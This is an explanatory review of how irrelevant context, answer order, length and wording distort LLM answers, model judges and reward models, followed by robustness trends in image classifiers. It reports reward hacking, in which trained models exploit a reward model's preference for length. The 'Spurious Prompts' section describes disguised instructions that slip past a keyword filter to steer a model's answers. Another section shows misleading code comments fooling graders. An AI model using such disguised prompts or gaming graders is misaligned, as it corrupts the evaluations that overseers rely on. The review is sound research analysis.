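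Ten tokens of invented words before a question were enough to cause noticeable instability on MMLU-Pro. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept rising up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. The affected questions also changed with length. For GPT-5.4, the effects of 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those of 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those of 10,000.

The result for ten tokens may mean that almost any change to the prompt would have the same effect. The noise floor measures how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same, but not how much they vary after another trivial edit, such as an extra line break. Comparing meaningless text with such edits would show whether it has an effect of its own or is one more example of sensitivity to format. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) proposes a framework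 that could help, since it applies seven kinds of change, including formatting and irrelevant context, at increasing strengths.

### Room to change

A model can score low on either measure because it answered few questions correctly even without the context. GPT-4.1's worst-tail degradation on Humanity's Last Exam was only 5.4 points, but its accuracy without the context was just 3.8%. Even if all its correct answers had been in a single tenth of the questions and the context had made every one wrong, the loss on that tenth would have been only 38 points. Zhang and colleagues warn about this and recommend reading the two measures together with accuracy.

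A model can become more sensitive to meaningless text even as its accuracy improves. Gemma 4 12B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 58.5% to 78.5% after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, but its worst-tail degradation also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Degradation may have risen partly because the model had more correct answers to lose. That can't fully explain the result for Qwen3.5-9B, whose degradation rose from 13.7 to 21.3 points while its accuracy rose by only 1.3 points.

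### Models that reason before answering

The main results come from models with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, which isn't how most people would use them for hard questions. On MMLU-Pro, a low level of reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.2% to 87.9% and sharply reduced both instability and worst-tail degradation. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce them further. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. A plausible explanation is that longer reasoning can correct a calculation but can't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

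Irrelevant text can also interfere with the reasoning. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put a long passage from Shakespeare's plays before problems and gave them to five models with reasoning turned on. The results for three of the models on GPQA were:

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after the passage | Change in length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% | 57.6% | −66% |
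| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% | 82.1% | −44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.6% | 89.6% | −16% |

All five models reasoned for less time after the passage. Fu and colleagues found the opposite with distractors inside a problem, which often led models into long series of doubts. Rodionov and colleagues looked for signs that the plays had confused the models and found only brief remarks that the text was irrelevant. The models mainly did less checking after reaching a first answer.

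A further experiment shows that the irrelevant text itself makes a model stop reasoning sooner. The researchers took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again, both with and without irrelevant text before the problem. The remaining reasoning was identical in both cases. The model finished within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with nothing before the problem and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text.

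These figures are averages over all the questions, so Gemini's score could have stayed at 89.6% even if some answers became right and as many became wrong. gpt-oss-120b lost 2.1 points on GPQA in the study that used invented words and 20.7 in the one that used Shakespeare. The studies also used different reasoning settings, so it isn't clear whether the text or the settings caused the difference.

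### Whether irrelevant prompts can steer a model

Zhang and colleagues drew their contexts at random, without trying to steer the answers. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, instead searched for irrelevant instructions that would have a particular effect. They had Qwen3.5-27B write 24 prompts that were supposed to be unrelated to the task, and a filter rejected any containing forbidden words, such as "calculate" for mathematics. They tested the prompts on sample questions and had the model write 24 variations on the best five, running this cycle three times. They then measured the best prompt's effect on new questions.

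One winning prompt for GSM8K describes the model as an archivist who burns a scroll until a single symbol is left. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks. PromptWizard is a program that writes a prompt tailored to each benchmark.

| | Best of seven general-purpose prompts | PromptWizard | Spurious prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
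| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

A limit on reply length may explain much of the success with the largest model. Batorski and colleagues allowed only 256 tokens per reply. In Rodionov and colleagues' study, the same model used an average of 1,664 tokens on problems from MATH-500, even with its reasoning mode turned off. If a prompt asked for step-by-step thinking, the model would therefore often run out of space before giving its answer. By contrast, the archivist prompt tells the model to keep its words "minimal and heavy". Another prompt, which works about as well as the specially chosen ones across all seven benchmarks, tells Qwen3.5-27B to give only the result, without an introduction or explanation.

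The researchers got a similar result with gibberish. When they replaced most of each prompt with strings such as "b9#yk-w3", Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% on GPQA, compared with 54.4% for the readable prompts. They conclude that a prompt doesn't have to make sense to improve accuracy. But the gibberish prompt printed in the paper still includes the plain English instructions "No extra text" and "Do not write more."

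Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that would make models choose option A. The best ones led Qwen3.5-27B to choose it on 99.7% of GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% for a direct instruction to pick the first answer. The paper's example expresses that instruction as a metaphor, describing a cave in which only the first breath leaves a visible cloud and telling the model to ignore all later breaths. With gibberish, the rate fell to 56.7%, so the meaning of the words evidently mattered.

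The prompts for producing wrong answers are similar. One is an instruction to select "the option that feels like a mistake in the weave". On OpenBookQA, where Qwen3.5-27B normally gets about 95% of questions right, prompts of this kind made it answer 81% wrongly. A filter that looks for forbidden words would miss these prompts. The effect is large, but it shows that a model can follow a disguised instruction, which is different from being steered by an irrelevant one.

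Batorski and colleagues checked whether the prompts that improved accuracy were related to the tasks. Comparing numerical summaries of the texts' meaning, they found that these prompts were about as dissimilar to the task descriptions as random unrelated prompts were. But that comparison wouldn't detect an instruction to be brief, which has nothing to do with mathematics or medicine. A better control would raise the limit on reply length and add a plain prompt that says only "Reply with the final answer and nothing else." If the prompt about the archivist and the burning scroll still produced higher accuracy than the plain one, the improvement would be harder to attribute to brevity.

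## Length, order and wording in models that grade answers

When irrelevant text leads a model to a wrong answer, it usually affects only that answer, but a fault in a model that grades other models' answers can also affect how models are trained and ranked. One kind of grader, the reward model, gives each answer a numerical score, and developers train a language model to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model gives extra credit for length, the language model learns to write longer answers. The other kind, the model judge, is a language model that picks the better of two answers or gives a single answer a mark. Researchers use judges to rank models on questions with no fixed answer and to recognise correct answers that a rigid scoring program would miss. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that running more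 comparisons makes such a ranking more precise but doesn't remove the judge's systematic bias from it.

### Swapping two answers

A judge model should choose the same answer whichever answer comes first. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot replies containing advertising, eight judges changed their choice with the order in 31.4% of cases on average, and the most consistent judge did so in 24.4%.

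Judges also change their verdicts when the input is unchanged, but less often. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 the same comparisons ten times each. The flip rate was about 3% for one judge and 6% to 8% for the other. Flip rates can also vary widely between questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's rate ranged from 0% to 46% across ten questions. A fairer control uses the same judges and items throughout. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) does this with judges that include five language models from 2026. The odds of a changed verdict were 4.7 times as high after a swap as after the addition of a neutral note. If the note changed 5% of verdicts, the swap would change about 20%.

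Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the swap test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each of 80 questions and showed each pair to three judges in both orders.

| | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
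| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

This was a hard test because two answers from one model are often about equally good. Position matters most when the answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

Some newer judges favour the second answer instead. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that depended on the order. It chose whichever answer came second in 794 of these cases and whichever came first in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second answer (273 cases against 27), while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more even (68 against 38). Researchers therefore can't apply the same correction for position to every judge.

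The effect on a ranking depends on how researchers arrange the answers. Suppose that a judge decides a share $q$ of comparisons by position alone and the rest by quality, and that a model deserves to win a share $w$. If the model's answer is in the favoured position in a share $r$ of the comparisons, then

$$\text{win rate}=(1-q)\,w+q\,r.$$

With $q=0.3$ and $w=0.7$, the model wins 79% of the time if its answer is always in the favoured position and 49% if it never is. Randomising the order gives 64%. Randomising treats all models equally, but it makes good and bad models look more alike. Zheng and colleagues propose running both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts disagree.

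A judge model can choose the same answer in both orders and still be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference verdict on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping the order did not change their choice, so they were wrong on 31% to 40% of those pairs. Where swapping did change their choice, they agreed with the reference on 47% to 51% of pairs. A figure near 50% is almost inevitable in that case, because when a swap reverses a choice between two answers, one of the two verdicts must be right and the other wrong.

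Marking answers one at a time doesn't entirely remove the effect of order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that marks can depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores or the criteria.

### Padding and completeness

Length is harder to test than order because a longer answer may be better, for example if it includes a step or a warning that the shorter one omits. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality with two kinds of pairs. In the first, the longer answer differs only by added filler. In the second, the shorter answer is missing part of the content. A judge that responds only to length will choose the longer answer in both cases, while one that responds to quality will choose it only in the second.

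On a scale where zero means no preference, three judges favoured padded answers by 0.24 to 0.44, while the fourth, Claude, scored −0.12, a slight preference for answers without padding. All four chose the more complete answer at least 88% of the time, so the three that favoured padding could recognise quality but also rewarded length.

A controlled test of length bias has to keep the facts, reasoning, correctness and layout the same in both answers, and show the pair in both orders. It also needs a neutral edit that keeps the length the same, to measure how often the grader's choice changes when length does not. Zheng and colleagues came close to this design in 2023, using 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list and inserted the new version above the old one, which added words but no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21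 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

Some reward models now favor shorter answers over longer ones. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as a grader's accuracy when the correct answer is longer minus its accuracy when the correct answer is shorter. The same measure can be calculated from the results of *One Bias After Another* (2026), which tested reward models on school mathematics problems with both concise and long-winded correct solutions.

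| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution long-winded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa seems to have relied on little besides length. After an intervention meant to cancel length's effect, its accuracy on the long-winded solutions fell to 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. The same intervention raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on them from 56.2% to 75.5%. This improvement suggests that length itself caused much of the newer models' difficulty, though the rewriting could also have contributed, since a language model expanded the solutions to two or three times their length and may have added mistakes.

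### Length as the source of higher rewards

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how far a preference for length carries over into training. They trained reward models on pairs of answers with one marked as better, then used reinforcement learning to make a 7-billion-parameter language model produce answers with higher rewards. The pairs came from three sources: WebGPT (general questions, with human preferences), Stack (technical questions, ranked by users' votes) and RLCD (conversations, with preferences generated by a program).

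To separate length from other improvements, they sorted the answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each group. If $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, and $\bar R_b$ is their average reward, the gain that doesn't come from length is

$$\text{NRG}=\frac{\sum_b n_b\left(\bar R_b^{\text{after}}-\bar R_b^{\text{before}}\right)}{\sum_b n_b}.$$

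Before training, a hypothetical model writes 80 short answers with a reward of 1 each and 20 long ones with a reward of 3 each. After training, it writes 20 short answers with a reward of 1.1 each and 80 long ones with a reward of 3.1 each. The average reward rises by 1.3, from 1.4 to 2.7, but the reward for answers of the same length rises by only 0.1, so about 92% of the gain comes from writing more long answers.

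| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Wins against the untrained version, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the untrained version, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Longer answers explained about 98% of the gain on WebGPT, 47% on Stack and 73% on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is the least reliable, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a second run that kept the model closer to its starting point, length explained 84.9% of the gain. On Stack, the answers were already near the length limit, so they had little room to grow.

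The last row of the table comes from a reward that ignored content and rose as an answer approached a target length. It worked about as well as the learned rewards, though the win rates come from model judges that may favour length. Such a bias can't fully explain the result, because when Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the untrained version, it won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, despite being longer than the answers from length-only training. Training for length may also have made the answers more descriptive.

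The preference data favored longer answers only slightly. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer matched the human preference 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most examples, and that their most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, followed length. Balancing the data for length gave mixed results. On Stack, it made answers shorter than they were before training, and judges preferred them to answers from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

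### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by win rate, which is how often a judge prefers a chatbot's answers to a baseline model's on 805 instructions. The judge and the baseline are both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if the chatbot's answers were the same length as the baseline's.

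They begin with the judge's preferences on all the instructions. Next, they fit a regression that predicts the probability that model $m$ beats the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$P(m\text{ wins})=\text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\text{len}_m-\text{len}_b}{\text{sd}}\big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

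The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The model term represents general quality, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. In the length term, sd is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. Finally, they set the length term to zero, keep the other fitted values and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

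Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4, $\phi$ is 1 and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, so the total is 0.36 and the predicted chance of winning is 59%. Without the length term, the predicted chance is 40%.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be either concise or detailed. The baseline model's ordinary win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

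The correction can create a new weakness. If someone cuts a model's bad answers to a few characters, the regression may attribute the losses to their length and predict that the model would do well at normal length. This trick raised one win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length effects reduced that to 12.2%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) objects that the method also needs both long and short answers from each model. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model always writes much more than the baseline, its score at equal length is an extrapolation.

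A deeper objection to length control is that longer answers may win because they contain more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes research that attributes their higher win rates mainly to this. If so, setting the length term to zero also removes credit for useful content. The regression can't separate a thorough answer from a padded one of the same length, so a length-controlled win rate guards against padding better than it measures quality. Pairs that differ only in filler avoid this problem, but researchers have to construct them.

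### Rewording the answers

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested in *reWordBench* whether rewording changes which answer a grader prefers. They took prompts and answers from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and altered them in 28 ways that should leave the better answer better. Most of the changes affect both answers equally, so any loss of style should cancel out. They tested ten of the highest-scoring graders on RewardBench as of December 2024. The table shows the accuracy of three of them before and after each change, where guessing would score 50%.

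| | Skywork-Reward-8B | InternLM2-20B | Skywork-Critic-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of quotation marks added | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
| Typing errors | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Formats of the two mathematics answers exchanged | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" on each line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
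| "# bad" on the right program, "# good" on the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

Swapping the formats exposes a shortcut in RewardBench's mathematics problems, where the correct solution always puts the final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. Two of these graders evidently relied on that difference, and InternLM2-20B did not. The comments on the programs make a claim about the code's quality without changing what it does, and the graders often followed that claim instead of checking the code.

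The size of the drop under paraphrase is less certain than the size of the drop from exchanging formats, which left the solutions themselves unchanged. A language model paraphrased the answers with no strict guarantee that their meaning stayed the same, and it may have removed the flaw that made one answer worse. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of the rewritten texts by hand.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give an answer $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores. For a prompt $x$ and a human score $s$, the training minimises

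$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly a difference between the two scores counts. On RewardBench's harder conversations, the average drop fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points. About half of that improvement came from a lower starting point, since accuracy on the original items fell from 70.6% to 66.4% while accuracy on the altered ones rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. The training used only paraphrases, but it also reduced the drop under other kinds of change.

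The new reward model also seemed to choose better answers. Wu and colleagues had it pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt, and compared its picks with those of an ordinary reward model. An automated judge preferred the new model's picks 57% to 58% of the time when the two answers differed in length by at most three tokens, so a bias toward longer answers doesn't explain the result. But these comparisons covered only 100 to 250 pairs per setting, and no people checked the judge's choices.

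### Spurious examples in post-training data

Models can also pick up irrelevant features directly from their training examples. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a Scale AI study, compared training data in which 10% or 90% of the examples had a spurious pattern, such as correct answers that all contain a date or are all numbers from 1 to 5.

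They trained three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, by three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked as good or bad. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test questions, averaged over the three models, with 10% and then 90% spurious examples.

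| Pattern in the correct answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on a text: all "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Questions on a text: found late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions on a text: contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Mathematics: contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
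| Mathematics: between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |

Training on more spurious examples was seriously harmful in some cases and harmless in others. SFT was harmed most when nearly all the training answers were "no answer", but its accuracy rose by 10.5 points when nearly all the mathematics answers were between 1 and 5. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task. They find DPO and KTO more robust in mathematics and SFT stronger on questions about a text. They also describe SFT as more susceptible to superficial cues in mathematics, although its accuracy rose slightly when more of the correct answers contained the common words.

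DPO may appear robust only because it changed the models very little. Its average accuracy stayed between 28.4% and 31.1% on questions about a text and between 77.5% and 78.7% in mathematics, whatever the training data contained. SFT also used three passes through the data, while DPO used one pass with much smaller steps. The paper doesn't report how the models scored before this training or after training on clean data. Those scores would show whether DPO resisted the spurious patterns or hardly learned from the examples.

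## Whether more accurate models are more robust

The eight cases give mixed evidence on whether more accurate models are more robust. An irrelevant clause in a mathematics problem reduced o1-preview's accuracy far less than that of Phi-3-mini, a weaker model. On Bench-C, however, the most accurate model on clean images lost the most accuracy on damaged ones. Gemma 4 12B became more sensitive to meaningless text during the training that made it more accurate. Among the X-ray networks trained with different pneumonia rates at the two hospitals, the one that scored highest on images from those hospitals scored lowest on images from Indiana.

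Some of the disagreement is about whether to measure a model's accuracy on damaged photographs or how much accuracy it loses on them. ResNet-50 classified many more damaged photographs correctly than AlexNet did, but it lost slightly more percentage points because its accuracy on undamaged photographs was much higher. A fair comparison needs an estimate of how much accuracy a model would normally lose, given its accuracy on undamaged photographs.

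### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) imagine two image classifiers, called P and Q here. Under a distribution shift, P's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and Q's falls from 90% to 76%. Q is more accurate on both tests, but it loses 14 points while P loses only 5.

To find out what loss is normal, the researchers took 78 ImageNet networks trained without any special method for robustness. They plotted each network's accuracy under the shift against its ordinary accuracy and fitted a line. If $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy that the line predicts for a network with ordinary accuracy $x$, the effective robustness of model $f$ is

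$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

The line is straight only on a scale of log odds, so that

$$\log\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)}=a+b\,\log\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Suppose that $b=1$ and $a=-\log 2$, which means that the shift halves the odds of a right answer for a typical network.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Predicted under the shift | Actual | Effective robustness |
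|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% (4 to 1) | 66.7% (2 to 1) | 75% | +8.3 points |
| Q | 90% (9 to 1) | 81.8% (4.5 to 1) | 76% | −5.8 points |

P is more robust than its ordinary accuracy predicts, while Q is less robust than predicted. Q is still one point more accurate under the shift, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants the most correct answers.

A method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both the original and the shifted data, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under the shift when a robustness method is applied to a particular network. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples showed this pattern on a test that counts the worst result from several neighbouring video frames. Their effective robustness averaged +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate than an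 ordinary ResNet-50.

The full study covered 204 networks and 213 test conditions. One test used ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and very few methods made a network more accurate on it than this relationship predicted. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied data, but its effects were small and inconsistent. In the best case, the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 points to 7.5, while one network trained on 300 million images scored slightly below its predicted accuracy. Training on random subsets of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

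The study also suggests that a good ImageNet-C score is weak evidence of robustness to natural shifts. Among networks with some special training, effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Training on artificial distortions can still help with some natural shifts. A network trained on heavily altered photographs was 11.2 points above the line on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

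Results on ImageNet-A were different because its makers had selected photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate networks, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. Progress on items that one model failed can therefore look much faster than progress in general. The same caution applies to SpuriVerse, whose questions came from GPT-4o's mistakes.

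Effective robustness also depends on which models define the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) uses networks trained on ImageNet as the baseline and notes that CLIP loses much less accuracy than earlier models under many shifts. The baseline networks have an advantage on ImageNet because they were trained on it. CLIP learned from captioned web images, so part of its smaller loss may just mean that it had no such advantage to lose.

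### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how widely the same pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple methods that look up the most similar training image to large neural networks. Each model took one test from the same source as its training data and another from a shifted source. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for. (The researchers first rescaled the accuracies in a way similar to log odds.)

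| Training data | Shifted test | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) | A newly collected version | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
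| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

Longer training, more data from the same source and different training settings moved models along the line but not away from it. The satellite result shows that even a worst-group measure, in this case accuracy in the region of the world where a model does worst, can rise steadily with ordinary accuracy.

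Despite the linear trend, every standard network in Taori and colleagues' ImageNetV2 results did worse under the shift. A high $R^2$ is easier to reach when the models range from very weak to very strong. If two models are within a percentage point of each other in accuracy, the line is little help in predicting which will do better on new data.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, models classify whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour and are tested on slides from a hospital that supplied no training images. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored between about 50%, the level of random guessing, and 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. The trend was also less regular for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, including Gaussian noise, although it was almost perfectly linear for fog.

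"Accuracy on the line" does not establish that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, because a shifted test can contain mostly items on which the shortcuts still work. Many researchers took it as a sign that they are rare, reasoning that if better models owed their scores to shortcuts, they would do worse once the shortcuts failed.

### Images on which the trend reverses

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for the items on which they don't. The researchers, based at MIT, trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset. For every model $i$ they recorded its ordinary accuracy $a_i$ and whether it got each shifted item $j$ right ($Z_{ij}=1$) or wrong ($Z_{ij}=0$). Their program, OODSelect, gives each item a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the weights step by step to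 make

$$\text{corr}(a,b)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2,\qquad b_i=\frac{\sum_j Z_{ij}s_j}{\sum_j s_j},$$

as small as possible. Here $b_i$ is model $i$'s accuracy on the selected items, $S$ is the number of items wanted, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for selecting too many or too few. The program is therefore searching for a large set of items on which better models do worse. Some of the models took no part in the search, and the researchers used these to measure the final correlation.

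In one study, researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth collection. Across all 71,433 images in the fifth collection, the models' ordinary accuracy and their accuracy on the fifth collection had a correlation of 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of those images (77%), the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse. In other datasets, subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower contained up to about half of a set of online comments, but only 6% of a set of sketches.

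*Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT EECS news article, states the result more strongly than the paper does. It quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data", and it describes some of the best models at one hospital as the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. The paper's correlation of −0.60 means that more accurate models tended to do worse on the subset, but the best model could still rank somewhere in the middle. The paper also counts images rather than patients.

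The 77% can also include many images on which the choice of model makes no difference. In this invented example, model P has the higher ordinary accuracy, and both models are tested on 100 new images.

| | Selected images (77) | Other images (23) | All images (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P gets right | 54 | 22 | 76 |
| Q gets right | 56 | 14 | 70 |

P is more accurate overall but gets two fewer of the selected images right. The models could both be right on 50 of those 77 images and both wrong on another 17, so that they differ on only ten. OODSelect can add images that all models get right, or all get wrong, with little effect on the correlation. The size of the subset therefore doesn't measure the share of images that a better model gets wrong more often, and the correlation doesn't show how much the models' accuracies differ.

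Several checks support the result. The strong positive correlation remained in random subsets, so the reversal doesn't come from using fewer images. A measure less affected by outliers gave the same result. The reversal was weaker but still present when the researchers chose the images with one family of networks and tested another. The proportion of normal X-rays was almost the same in the subset (39%) as in the full set (38%), so a general tendency of some models to answer "abnormal" can't easily explain the reversal.

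Wrong labels are harder to rule out. When an image has the wrong label, an accurate model will usually give the true answer and be marked wrong, while a weak model will sometimes match the wrong label by chance. With enough such images, better models would score lower even if they used no shortcut. Salaudeen and colleagues found a correlation near zero on the images that models misclassified most often, which they take as evidence that their method doesn't confuse shortcuts with general difficulty or random label errors. But nearly all models fail on those images, so their scores can't differ much and a correlation was unlikely to appear.

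Results from vision-language models that had no training on the task are some evidence against wrong labels as the main cause. Accurate models of this kind should also disagree with wrong labels, yet their accuracy on the selected items rose with their accuracy on ordinary ones, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers warn against taking this as proof of robustness, because both sets of items may be equally new to these models, or equally familiar if the models saw these public datasets in training.

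It is also unclear which shortcuts are responsible. The X-ray subsets differed from the full set in patients' sex and race and in how often medical devices were visible. The difference in devices fits the earlier findings about chest drains. Most of the other datasets have no such records, and automatically generated descriptions of the subsets were inconsistent. A hospital that wanted to use a different model for the affected patients would first need a way to recognise them.

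The published abstract says the positive trend "can be" an artifact of averaging over different kinds of items. An earlier version said it often is, but the more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

### Tests that reward every correlation

A Stanford study with the same lead author, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025), argues that so many tests produce a line because they contain no shift that makes spurious correlations harmful. The paper calls a benchmark misspecified if a model can use every correlation in its training data and still do well on the shifted test.

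An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), states that a test is valid only if its data reverse the correlation between the spurious feature and the answer or make the spurious feature a sufficiently weak and noisy signal.

A version of the bird task shows why a small shift isn't enough. Suppose one model uses only the bird and is right 85% of the time. Another also uses the background, and is right 97% of the time when the background matches the bird and 60% of the time when it doesn't.

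| Share of test pictures with a matching background | Bird only | Bird and background |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 85% | 95.2% |
| 80% | 85% | 89.6% |
| 50% | 85% | 78.5% |
| 10% | 85% | 63.7% |

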